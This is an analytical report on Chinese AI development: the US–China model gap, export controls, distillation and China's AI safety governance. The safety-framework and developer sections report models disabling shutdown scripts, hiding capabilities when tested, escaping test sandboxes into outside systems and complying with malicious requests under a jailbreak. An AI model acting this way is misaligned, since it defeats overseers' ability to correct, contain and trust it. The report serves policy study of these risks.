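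Qian concluded in the spring of 2026 that Chinese thinking was converging on a slow, physical route to AGI, unlike the fast software route that American companies favour. She suspects that each country's theory suits its circumstances, since China has factories and robots but few advanced chips.

Her conclusion fits the professors better than the companies. In Liang's staircase, AI develops its own successor before it gets a body. He also said that world models had little to do with the upper limit of intelligence, and that coding agents were the most important work for now. Tang's self-training is also a software loop, and both plans resemble those of American AI companies.

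The scientists still matter because they advise the government. If officials expect AGI to come through years of work with robots, they will see less reason to hurry and will regard a robot factory as progress towards AGI. They could also be slow to notice if the software route worked.

### Belief in AGI without belief in superintelligence

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the impression that Chinese companies were becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they were coming to believe in AGI but not in artificial superintelligence.

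The first half is well supported, and it makes much of what Western writers were saying in 2025 out of date. That year, the policy analyst Dean Ball thanked God that China didn't seem very AGI-pilled, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that the race to AGI was between American companies. Several Chinese companies now have the same goal, though far less computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claims that the Chinese "don't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence", but for self-improvement this is no longer true of company leaders. The sceptics' case has held up best on the role of the state, since there is still no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

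The second half of the judgement is less certain. Wu explicitly named superintelligence as the goal. Tang describes AGI as capturing "the aggregation of all human intelligence", which is well beyond any single person and would count as superintelligence by most definitions. An AI that can develop its own next version, as in Liang's fourth step, might not stay at the human level for long.

Most of these leaders don't seem to expect the first company to build such a machine to take everything. Liang thinks several enormous companies will share the market, and that anyone who tries to keep the benefits of AI for themselves will be "abandoned by history". He intends to publish the weights of his strongest models, which would be foolish in a contest for permanent dominance. He wants to narrow the American lead to six months or three, and he expects Chinese AI to win customers mainly by being cheaper.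 All this may be sincere, but companies that are behind also have an obvious reason to say that being first doesn't matter much.

Chinese founders and someone like Aschenbrenner disagree less about how capable AI will become than about what happens next. The claim that Beijing isn't racing is also less reassuring than it used to be, because a Chinese company could automate its own research without anyone in the Party having decided that China should.

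### What would settle it

The evidence so far suggests that Beijing has not begun a sprint to superintelligence, so an American sprint could still provoke one. The clearest proof that China had started would be an order from the central leadership to take advanced chips from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and give them to a single training project. Those companies would have to turn away paying customers, and the AI Plus initiative would suffer. A government would accept that only if it thought building superintelligence first mattered more than putting AI to use. The order would also be hard to keep secret, because both companies report to foreign shareholders and their cloud customers would notice the shortage.

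Other signs would be easier to misread. One scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* is a very powerful Chinese model that is never released outside laboratories and ministries. That would be alarming, but officials might hold a model back only because they feared what hackers would do with it. A date for AGI in the next policy document would be a stronger hint than the word "explore", though officials could include one without doing anything to meet it.

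No event could show as clearly that China isn't racing to build superintelligence, since its government could always start later. The strongest evidence would be China's response if an American company showed that its AI could build a better successor without help. Chinese leaders could hardly claim not to know of the idea, because the Party's theory journal warned about an intelligence explosion in November 2026. If they still left the country's chips divided among a dozen competing companies, it would be very hard to argue that they believed in a race to superintelligence.

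## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and why

Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to about eight months. The gap changed during the year, but the estimates differed mostly because people compared different models, used different tests, and counted from different dates.

### Measuring a gap in months

The gap is usually measured as the time since an American model first reached the score a Chinese model has now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured it this way using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days before Raschka's December 3 calculation, a gap of about three months.

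On the same index, the same model was only 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot published its weights. The gap then grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. Developers had been able to use the model over the internet since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when it was 52 days behind. None of these figures is a forecast of when Moonshot will match the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

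Chinese and American models also rarely get exactly the same score. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that range. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, then the best open model at hacking, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and its GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April.

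Counting from April gives six months, which is probably a little short, since American developers must have passed 160 before that release. Counting from March gives seven, which is a little long. The choice of starting month changes the answer by only a month here, but it would matter much more if the American releases had been half a year apart. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a trend line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

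Epoch's hacking index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build a working attack. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few of these tests. The estimate also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro by a week, a model Moonshot says it trained without hacking material.

### Which tests to believe

The largest recent estimate of the gap comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were two months old.

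CAISI uses a method used toேscore school exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)). A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about 73 percent of the time when its ability is 1 higher than the difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

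The choice of tests probably mattered more than the formula. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, within three points of GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. When both models are near the top of a test, a big difference in ability can look tiny. This is also a reason to be careful with the 2.7 percent difference between the best Chinese and American models that Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index.

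*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found the same pattern for open models generally. They were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Public tests can make the gap look smaller because developers can tune a model to them, and the answers can end up in its training data by accident. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, so its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

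Honest readings of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, can differ widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model, released in July, beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts told the South China Morning Post the gap with American models could shrink to "weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

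A week after the launch, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, the model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. One could fairly say, then, that China had caught up in web design but not in cybersecurity.

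Britain's AISI had already measured other Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Epoch AI has also published a general estimate covering open models released since January 2026.

| Published | Source | Models and skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
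| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | About 3 months |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. On Epoch's general index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and at times by as much as 14. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on the day of its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four the following May. The gap probably narrowed somewhat in the second half of 2026, though two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

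### What the comparisons leave out

Most of these estimates cover only open-weight models, so they miss the best model of any Chinese company that keeps that model's weights private, as Alibaba does with its largest Qwen models. The omission made little difference in April 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same day, scored 151.6. It could matter a great deal if more Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

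Raschka measures the gap from the date the American model became available to the public, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it 117 days later, a longer delay than the entire gap he found for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, which partly offsets this error, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

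### Chips

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. New capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China's total grew at that rate, it would reach the current American level in a little over two years. This comparison somewhat overstates Chinese companies' disadvantage because they rent chips abroad, but two years is still far longer than the three to eight months by which their models trail.

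American export controls account for much of the shortage. The rules have changed repeatedly:

- **October 2022:** The Biden administration required licences to sell China chips above set limits for processing speed and for the rate at which chips exchange data. That stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which kept most of the speed but exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.
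- **October 2023:** Washington dropped the data-exchange condition, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which is much slower at training but good at running finished models.
- **December 2024:** The controls expanded to high-bandwidth memory, a part that Huawei needs for its own AI chips.
- **April to August 2025:** The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue.
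- **December 2025:** Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has roughly six times the processing power of the H20.
- **November 2026:** A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Until then, Chinese developers could legally train on Nvidia chips in another country without importing any.

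Chinese companies are short of computing capacity. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity, Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

The November rule could hurt more than the earlier ones. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas chips entirely. Suppose a company is two months behind when it releases a model. Just before its next release, it will be eight months behind if it releases every six months, or 14 months behind if it releases once a year. But a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to overstate the harm, and the rule had been in force for only two weeks by early December.

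### Money, people and efficiency

A shortage of chips also leaves companies short of money, because they can't sell answers they lack the computing power to produce. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to the Stanford report that Caixin Global covered. Three leading Chinese start-ups together raised about $13 billion in the summer of 2026. Nathan Lambert, the American campaigner for open models, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term contest is more about economics than ability. He also thinks closed laboratories may gain a technical advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. If so, companies with few paying customers will fall further behind.

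A lack of talent probably explains very little of the gap. According to Caixin Global, China accounts for 41 percent of the top AI papers, more than any other country. The best Chinese engineers also seem to do more with each chip, or at least to spend much less computing power on a model of a given quality. Epoch AI's data include these estimates:

| Model | Released | Score | Training compute (operations) |
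|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

On these estimates, Moonshot's model came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing power. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the real ratio could be quite different. Moonshot needed less computing power partly because its model came out five months later, when better methods were widely known.

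Chinese models have also been cheap to run. AISI paid about $0.28 per hacking task at DeepSeek V4 Pro's advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, which performed similarly on them. The price advantage is smaller at the top of the market. Willison points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per word as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model a huge number of questions and tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves a lot of computing power, because the other developer has already done the trial and error behind those answers. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

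On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters, but China's Cyberspace Administration was reportedly looking into DeepSeek's and Moonshot's use of Claude.

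Sources disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a company that copied their answers would learn less about hacking than about other things. But Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking. Claude Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Kimi K3, and a model as large as Kimi K3 takes months to train, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5 only in the last stage of training. It could have used older Claude models throughout.

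Distillation fits the pattern of Chinese models being close behind, cheap to train and weaker on unfamiliar tests, but so do good engineering and tuning to public tests. The unnamed official may be right, but the public evidence better supports the more modest claim that distillation is one important cause. The evidence would be much stronger if American companies blocked distillation and the gap then widened over several releases.

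### What safety rules would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the safety rules now under discussion would cost too little to affect the race. He estimates the cost at about 1 percent, and thinks the next round of proposals, which might include outside safety audits and devices that verify where chips are, would add perhaps another 1 percent. He also points out that some of the people who warn loudest that safety rules would help China are in favour of selling it Nvidia chips.

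Going by Epoch's figures, if computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a company that loses 1 percent of it falls roughly four days behind where it would have been, and one that loses 2 percent falls about eight days behind. Even eight days is small compared with a 13-week lead. Selling China enough chips to raise its share of the world's computing power from 10 to 20 percent would be a far bigger change.

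Alexander's readers mostly criticized the 1 percent figure. One pointed out that safety advocates often ask to limit training runs to the size of the last generation. At current growth rates, a limit that lasted a year would stop companies from using about 60 percent of the computing power they could otherwise put into a run. Another said that verifying the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centres, but thought the United States might do this anyway to enforce its export controls.

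That reader also cited the European Union, which said its AI Act would help it compete but still has a weak AI industry. Others replied that Europe's technology companies had struggled for many reasons long before the act. China's AI industry, by contrast, has done well under heavy rules, but neither example shows what effect the rules had.

Another reader separated "light" rules, which a country can sensibly adopt alone, from "heavy" ones, such as a halt to frontier development, which make little sense without an international agreement. Alexander's estimate of 1 percent is plausible for the light rules but can't be applied to the heavy ones, so a politician who cited it in support of a cap on training would be misleading people.

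### A four-week test on a 13-week lead

How much a safety test sets companies back also depends on what has to wait for it. Suppose American companies are 13 weeks ahead, both in their laboratories and in the products they sell, and a law requires four weeks of testing for each new model.

| Rule | Lead inside the laboratory | Lead in public models |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
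| Only public release waits | 13 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Development itself waits | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |

If development stops during the test, the company loses 31 percent of its lead. Stopping for three generations in a row would use up 12 of the 13 weeks, unless Chinese companies faced similar delays. If only the public release waits, engineers can keep using the new model and start on the next one, so the internal lead stays the same.

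The company still loses four weeks of sales and user feedback if it delays a release. But Chinese developers can't distill a model they can't use, so some of their progress would be delayed too.

People who fear that the first superintelligence will decide everything should care mostly about the internal lead, so they have less reason to object to tests before release than people who define victory as market share. Trump's June 2026 order affects only release, since it asks companies to submit models 30 days beforehand. The earlier draft asked for 90 days, almost exactly the gap Raschka found in December, although companies could have done some of their own testing in that time.

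Testing a model before public release is less useful against dangers that arise inside the laboratory. If the model could escape control while its developer was using it for research, the test would come too late. The tests that address this danger are the ones that use up the internal lead.

### Racing harder or seeking agreement

Axios reported that until July 2026, American officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A lead of only three months lets people who want to beat China argue that America has no time to spare and should tighten chip controls, stop distillation and avoid anything that slows its companies down.

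The same three-month lead can also support the opposite conclusion. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead so that America could afford to stop for six months. Three months is too short for that, so a six-month pause would need China's agreement. It is also probably too short to secure lasting dominance, even at the pace of military progress Aschenbrenner expects.

Dangerous abilities also spread quickly when the American lead is small. AISI treats the four-to-seven-month gap in hacking as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that users had not yet received.

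The choice between racing and negotiating therefore depends more on whether Washington can widen the gap than on its current size. Anthropic thinks stricter controls could help produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. So far, a roughly sevenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of less than a year, which suggests that followers can make up for a large shortage of computing power. But Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad throughout that period, and Washington twice loosened its own rules, so strict controls have not yet been tested. The November 2026 rule is a better test. If it works, the next major Chinese models should come out later or be further behind American models at release.

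## How China handles AI risk at home

China has very strict binding rules on the content AI models produce for the public. Its official warnings about losing control of AI have become much more serious since 2024, but most of them are in documents that don't bind companies. Western writers make two opposite claims about this system, each of which is partly right. Some say China ignores AI risk, so any caution in America gives away the lead. Others say China regulates AI more strictly than any Western country.

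### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who calls for *anquan* in AI may want to protect personal data used by chatbots, defend the power grid against cyberattacks, or keep the public from reading criticism of the Party. The term also covers ensuring that people can still switch off a superintelligence. Translators have to choose one English word each time, and Western readers who see "AI safety" may assume that it means what an American laboratory means by it.

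A national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 1, 2025, combines several of these aims. According to Alex Colville of China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, developers have to write at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content the service offers, and update them at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 risks. Some, such as discrimination and privacy violations, would be familiar to Western testers, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security.

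A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample questions. They test whether a model treats campaigning for human rights as a possible threat to state power, and talk of Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity. In some questions, academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism.

Colville then asked three Chinese models for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, a harmless request. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's Qwen suggested a few. He reached the DeepSeek model through an outside service, so the political restrictions seem to be trained into the model itself and not only applied by a filter on DeepSeek's website.

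Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville thinks this belief deserves caution. His evidence supports his view of which risks China puts first, but it doesn't show that the concern about technical risks is a pretence. A 2024 forerunner of the standard told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, though it set no test for any of these. That July, a major Party decision called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage on public safety. According to an interview published by China Media Project, this was the first time a document at that level had used the term for something other than control of content.

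### What a chatbot has to pass

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

1. It checks its training data. The 2024 forerunner of the standard told developers to reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material was illegal or harmful.
2. It tests the model on its question bank, against the 90 percent pass mark. The forerunner also asked for 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and at most 5 percent of the second, so it couldn't pass by going silent whenever politics came up.
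3. It files the results with the Cyberspace Administration and waits for the approval it needs to launch.
4. After the launch, the 2023 rules on generative AI make the company responsible for what the chatbot produces. If it finds illegal output, it has to stop it, retrain the model and tell the authorities.
5. It labels what the chatbot makes. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed a notice that people can see or hear, and a hidden marker in the file. Social media platforms have to look for the marker and warn their users when they find it.

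Unlike the European Union and the United States, China requires companies to get a chatbot approved before launch, so it is stricter on this point.

The 2023 rules, however, apply only to services offered to the public in China. A company can train a model of any size and let its own engineers use it without filing anything, so the rules don't cover dangers that arise inside the laboratory. The EU's AI Act goes further, at least on paper. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its accompanying code of practice names loss of control as one of them. California requires large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, but China has no binding rule of either kind.

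*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes guidelines for AI agents that China's Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued in May 2026. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, blocking it and repairing the damage. Users have final authority over the decisions an agent makes for itself.

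That last rule is hard to apply because a user who has to approve every step gets little benefit from an agent, while one who approves a whole task at the start isn't really controlling the agent. A duty to "improve" is also hard to enforce without a minimum standard. The guidelines show that regulators have noticed the problem, but are much less precise than the rules on chatbot answers.

### Three versions of the safety framework

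China's fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. It is published by TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. TC260 is China's most influential AI standards body, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis. The committee has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024, and the language on loss of control has changed each time.

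| Version | What it says about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | This could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and some models have resisted shutdown or broken out of tests |

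TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) came out with an official English text and was meant to build agreement among governments, companies and researchers. It treated loss of control as a future possibility that nobody could rule out. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary posted on the regulator's website after the framework's second version came out explained that the new principle in that version was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

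TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which China's internet regulator oversaw, no longer treats loss of control as only a future risk. Its preface refers to a "self-accelerating" trend in which models improve themselves recursively, and calls for vigilance about whether this will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. This trend is close to the American idea of recursive self-improvement.

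A box in the text lists cases the industry has reported. Some models disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Others detected that they were being tested and hid what they could do. One broke out of a test environment and into another organisation's real systems to improve its score. The framework names no company, but the last case matches a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models on a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

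The framework covers both safety and security, as the word *anquan* does. The chapter that lists models deceiving their testers as a risk also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The framework calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks, but it describes promoting innovation as the first task.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is not binding. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the Chinese government issued it, which makes it sound more like an order than it is. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against, and said that companies that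 follow it will earn more trust from their users. Because Chinese regulators can delay a launch, the framework probably has more force than voluntary guidance would have in the West, but nobody can say how much more.

A national AI law could make parts of the framework legally binding, but China doesn't have one yet. The State Council listed a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that on November 3 the planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Neither Sun nor the agency gave a date for a law.

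### What Chinese developers do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI safety. Among other things, they promised to have people try to make their models misbehave before release. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" with American developers. Colville points out that ten of the signatories also contributed to the standard that puts core socialist values first, so they may have understood "safety" differently from American developers.

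American companies have mostly gone further than Chinese ones in writing down what they would do about dangerous AI abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that tests AI for such abilities, lists twelve developers with a published policy. The list, which dates from September 2025 or later, includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no company from mainland China.

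The best-developed Chinese equivalent is the risk framework that Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory first published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against them. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking or for doing AI research without supervision. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. These results are badly out of date, since by October 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser.

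Outside graders have given Chinese AI companies low marks for safety. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F in its safety index of July 2025. That December it gave both a D and Alibaba a D-minus. No company scored above a C-plus, though, and the American companies Meta and xAI also got a D. The scores depend partly on whether companies publish their policies, so they may not reflect work that Chinese companies do for their regulator but don't publish.

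In September 2025, the US testing centre CAISI used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI has an interest in the result, and it tested the downloaded model without the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. But anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can also download it without those filters. The same version of R1 gave Colville the approved answer about Uyghur culture, so DeepSeek had evidently trained it to be more careful about politics than about making bombs or viruses.

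More encouragingly, Moonshot gave up a measurable ability it could have sold, which few companies anywhere have done. In October 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, The Next Web reported. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

The removal had only a small effect, however. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 percent. The new one scored 48 points higher, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal. Moonshot therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase, probably because a model that gets much better at programming in general also gets better at breaking into programs. Since the weights are public, somebody else can also train the model on the missing material.

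Chinese agents have also begun to misbehave as American ones do. In August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment, or sandbox, of Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) credits the finding to Frontier Security, an American company, and says the model exploited a loophole during a cybersecurity test. She adds that some Chinese agents have shown the same deceptive tendencies that caused alarm in the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

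Thorbecke expects more of this, since Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents and even people with no technical background are keen to try them. On the evidence so far, Chinese developers are well aware of the risk, but they have been slower than the leading American companies to say publicly what they would do about it.

### An association instead of an institute

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a coalition of existing organisations rather than an agency, with members including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry.

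With a coalition, the government could raise the standing of several institutions that all claim to be the experts, instead of having to choose among them for a single agency. The experts also seem to have done much of the work of setting up the association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for how China governs frontier AI, though they think it faces substantial difficulties at home.

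The association gives foreigners a point of contact they previously lacked, but its members do the testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT both evaluate models, while the Beijing Academy mostly brings researchers together. AI Frontiers also lists limited resources among the association's weaknesses. Britain's institute depends on companies' cooperation for early access to models, but it has its own testers and budget and reports to a minister. The Chinese association's members also include laboratories that build models, which gives them useful knowledge but also a stake in the test results.

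### How worried the leadership is

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Nearly any leader could say that, and it is unclear from the phrase whether he was thinking of AI systems that resist control or companies that disobey the government.

Other officials have named more specific dangers, though not always the same ones. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Chen's first concern was that deepfakes and foreign influence campaigns could damage social stability, and his second was cyberattacks. He had some grounds for the second, because that month a small Californian company showed how it could use AI tools to simulate a major breach of WeChat,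 an app that much of daily life in China depends on. Tencent, WeChat's owner, has since dealt with the weakness.

The strongest official warning so far came on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

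The Party uses *Qiushi* to tell officials how it thinks about a subject, so a sentence there carries far more weight than a scientist's interview and makes the topic safe to raise. An official who wants money for research on controlling AI can now quote the Party's own journal instead of relying on an American's warnings. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which makes an editor's oversight unlikely.

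But the warning is one sentence in a long essay about global governance. Much of the rest is about the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international negotiations and unnamed countries that use export controls to split the industry. Some readers took the warning as the journal's own view and saw no change of policy in it. The essay doesn't propose slowing AI down. It also came out three days before Xi met Trump, when Beijing had a reason to look responsible.

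An earlier article on the *Qiushi* website gives more reason to suspect a political purpose. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), written just after the Hugging Face incident, Zhong Yan explained Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips because making them is its only goal. The article cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. It also gave the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. It then blamed the United States, saying that companies there follow the market and pay too little attention to safety.

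The explanation is accurate enough, and many Americans would agree with the criticism. But it is easy for the Chinese press to write about loss of control when an American company is at fault. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of its sandbox the next month, and a similar article about Moonshot would be much better evidence that the concern is sincere.

Chinese scientists had been making the argument long before the Party's press did. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI recalled in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion of frontier risks took off in 2023, after ChatGPT. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* looks at the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo because people like them help to shape policy. Zhou, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has argued that safety should improve at the same pace as ability, along a 45-degree line, and that it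 has fallen well behind. In January 2026 People's Daily printed a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The *Qiushi* sentence therefore looks more like an idea that spread gradually from scientists to the Party than a sudden change of view.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that worried American companies. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel such risks, though he accepted the need for balance. Thorbecke treats the remark as a sign of how unhelpful the debate has become.

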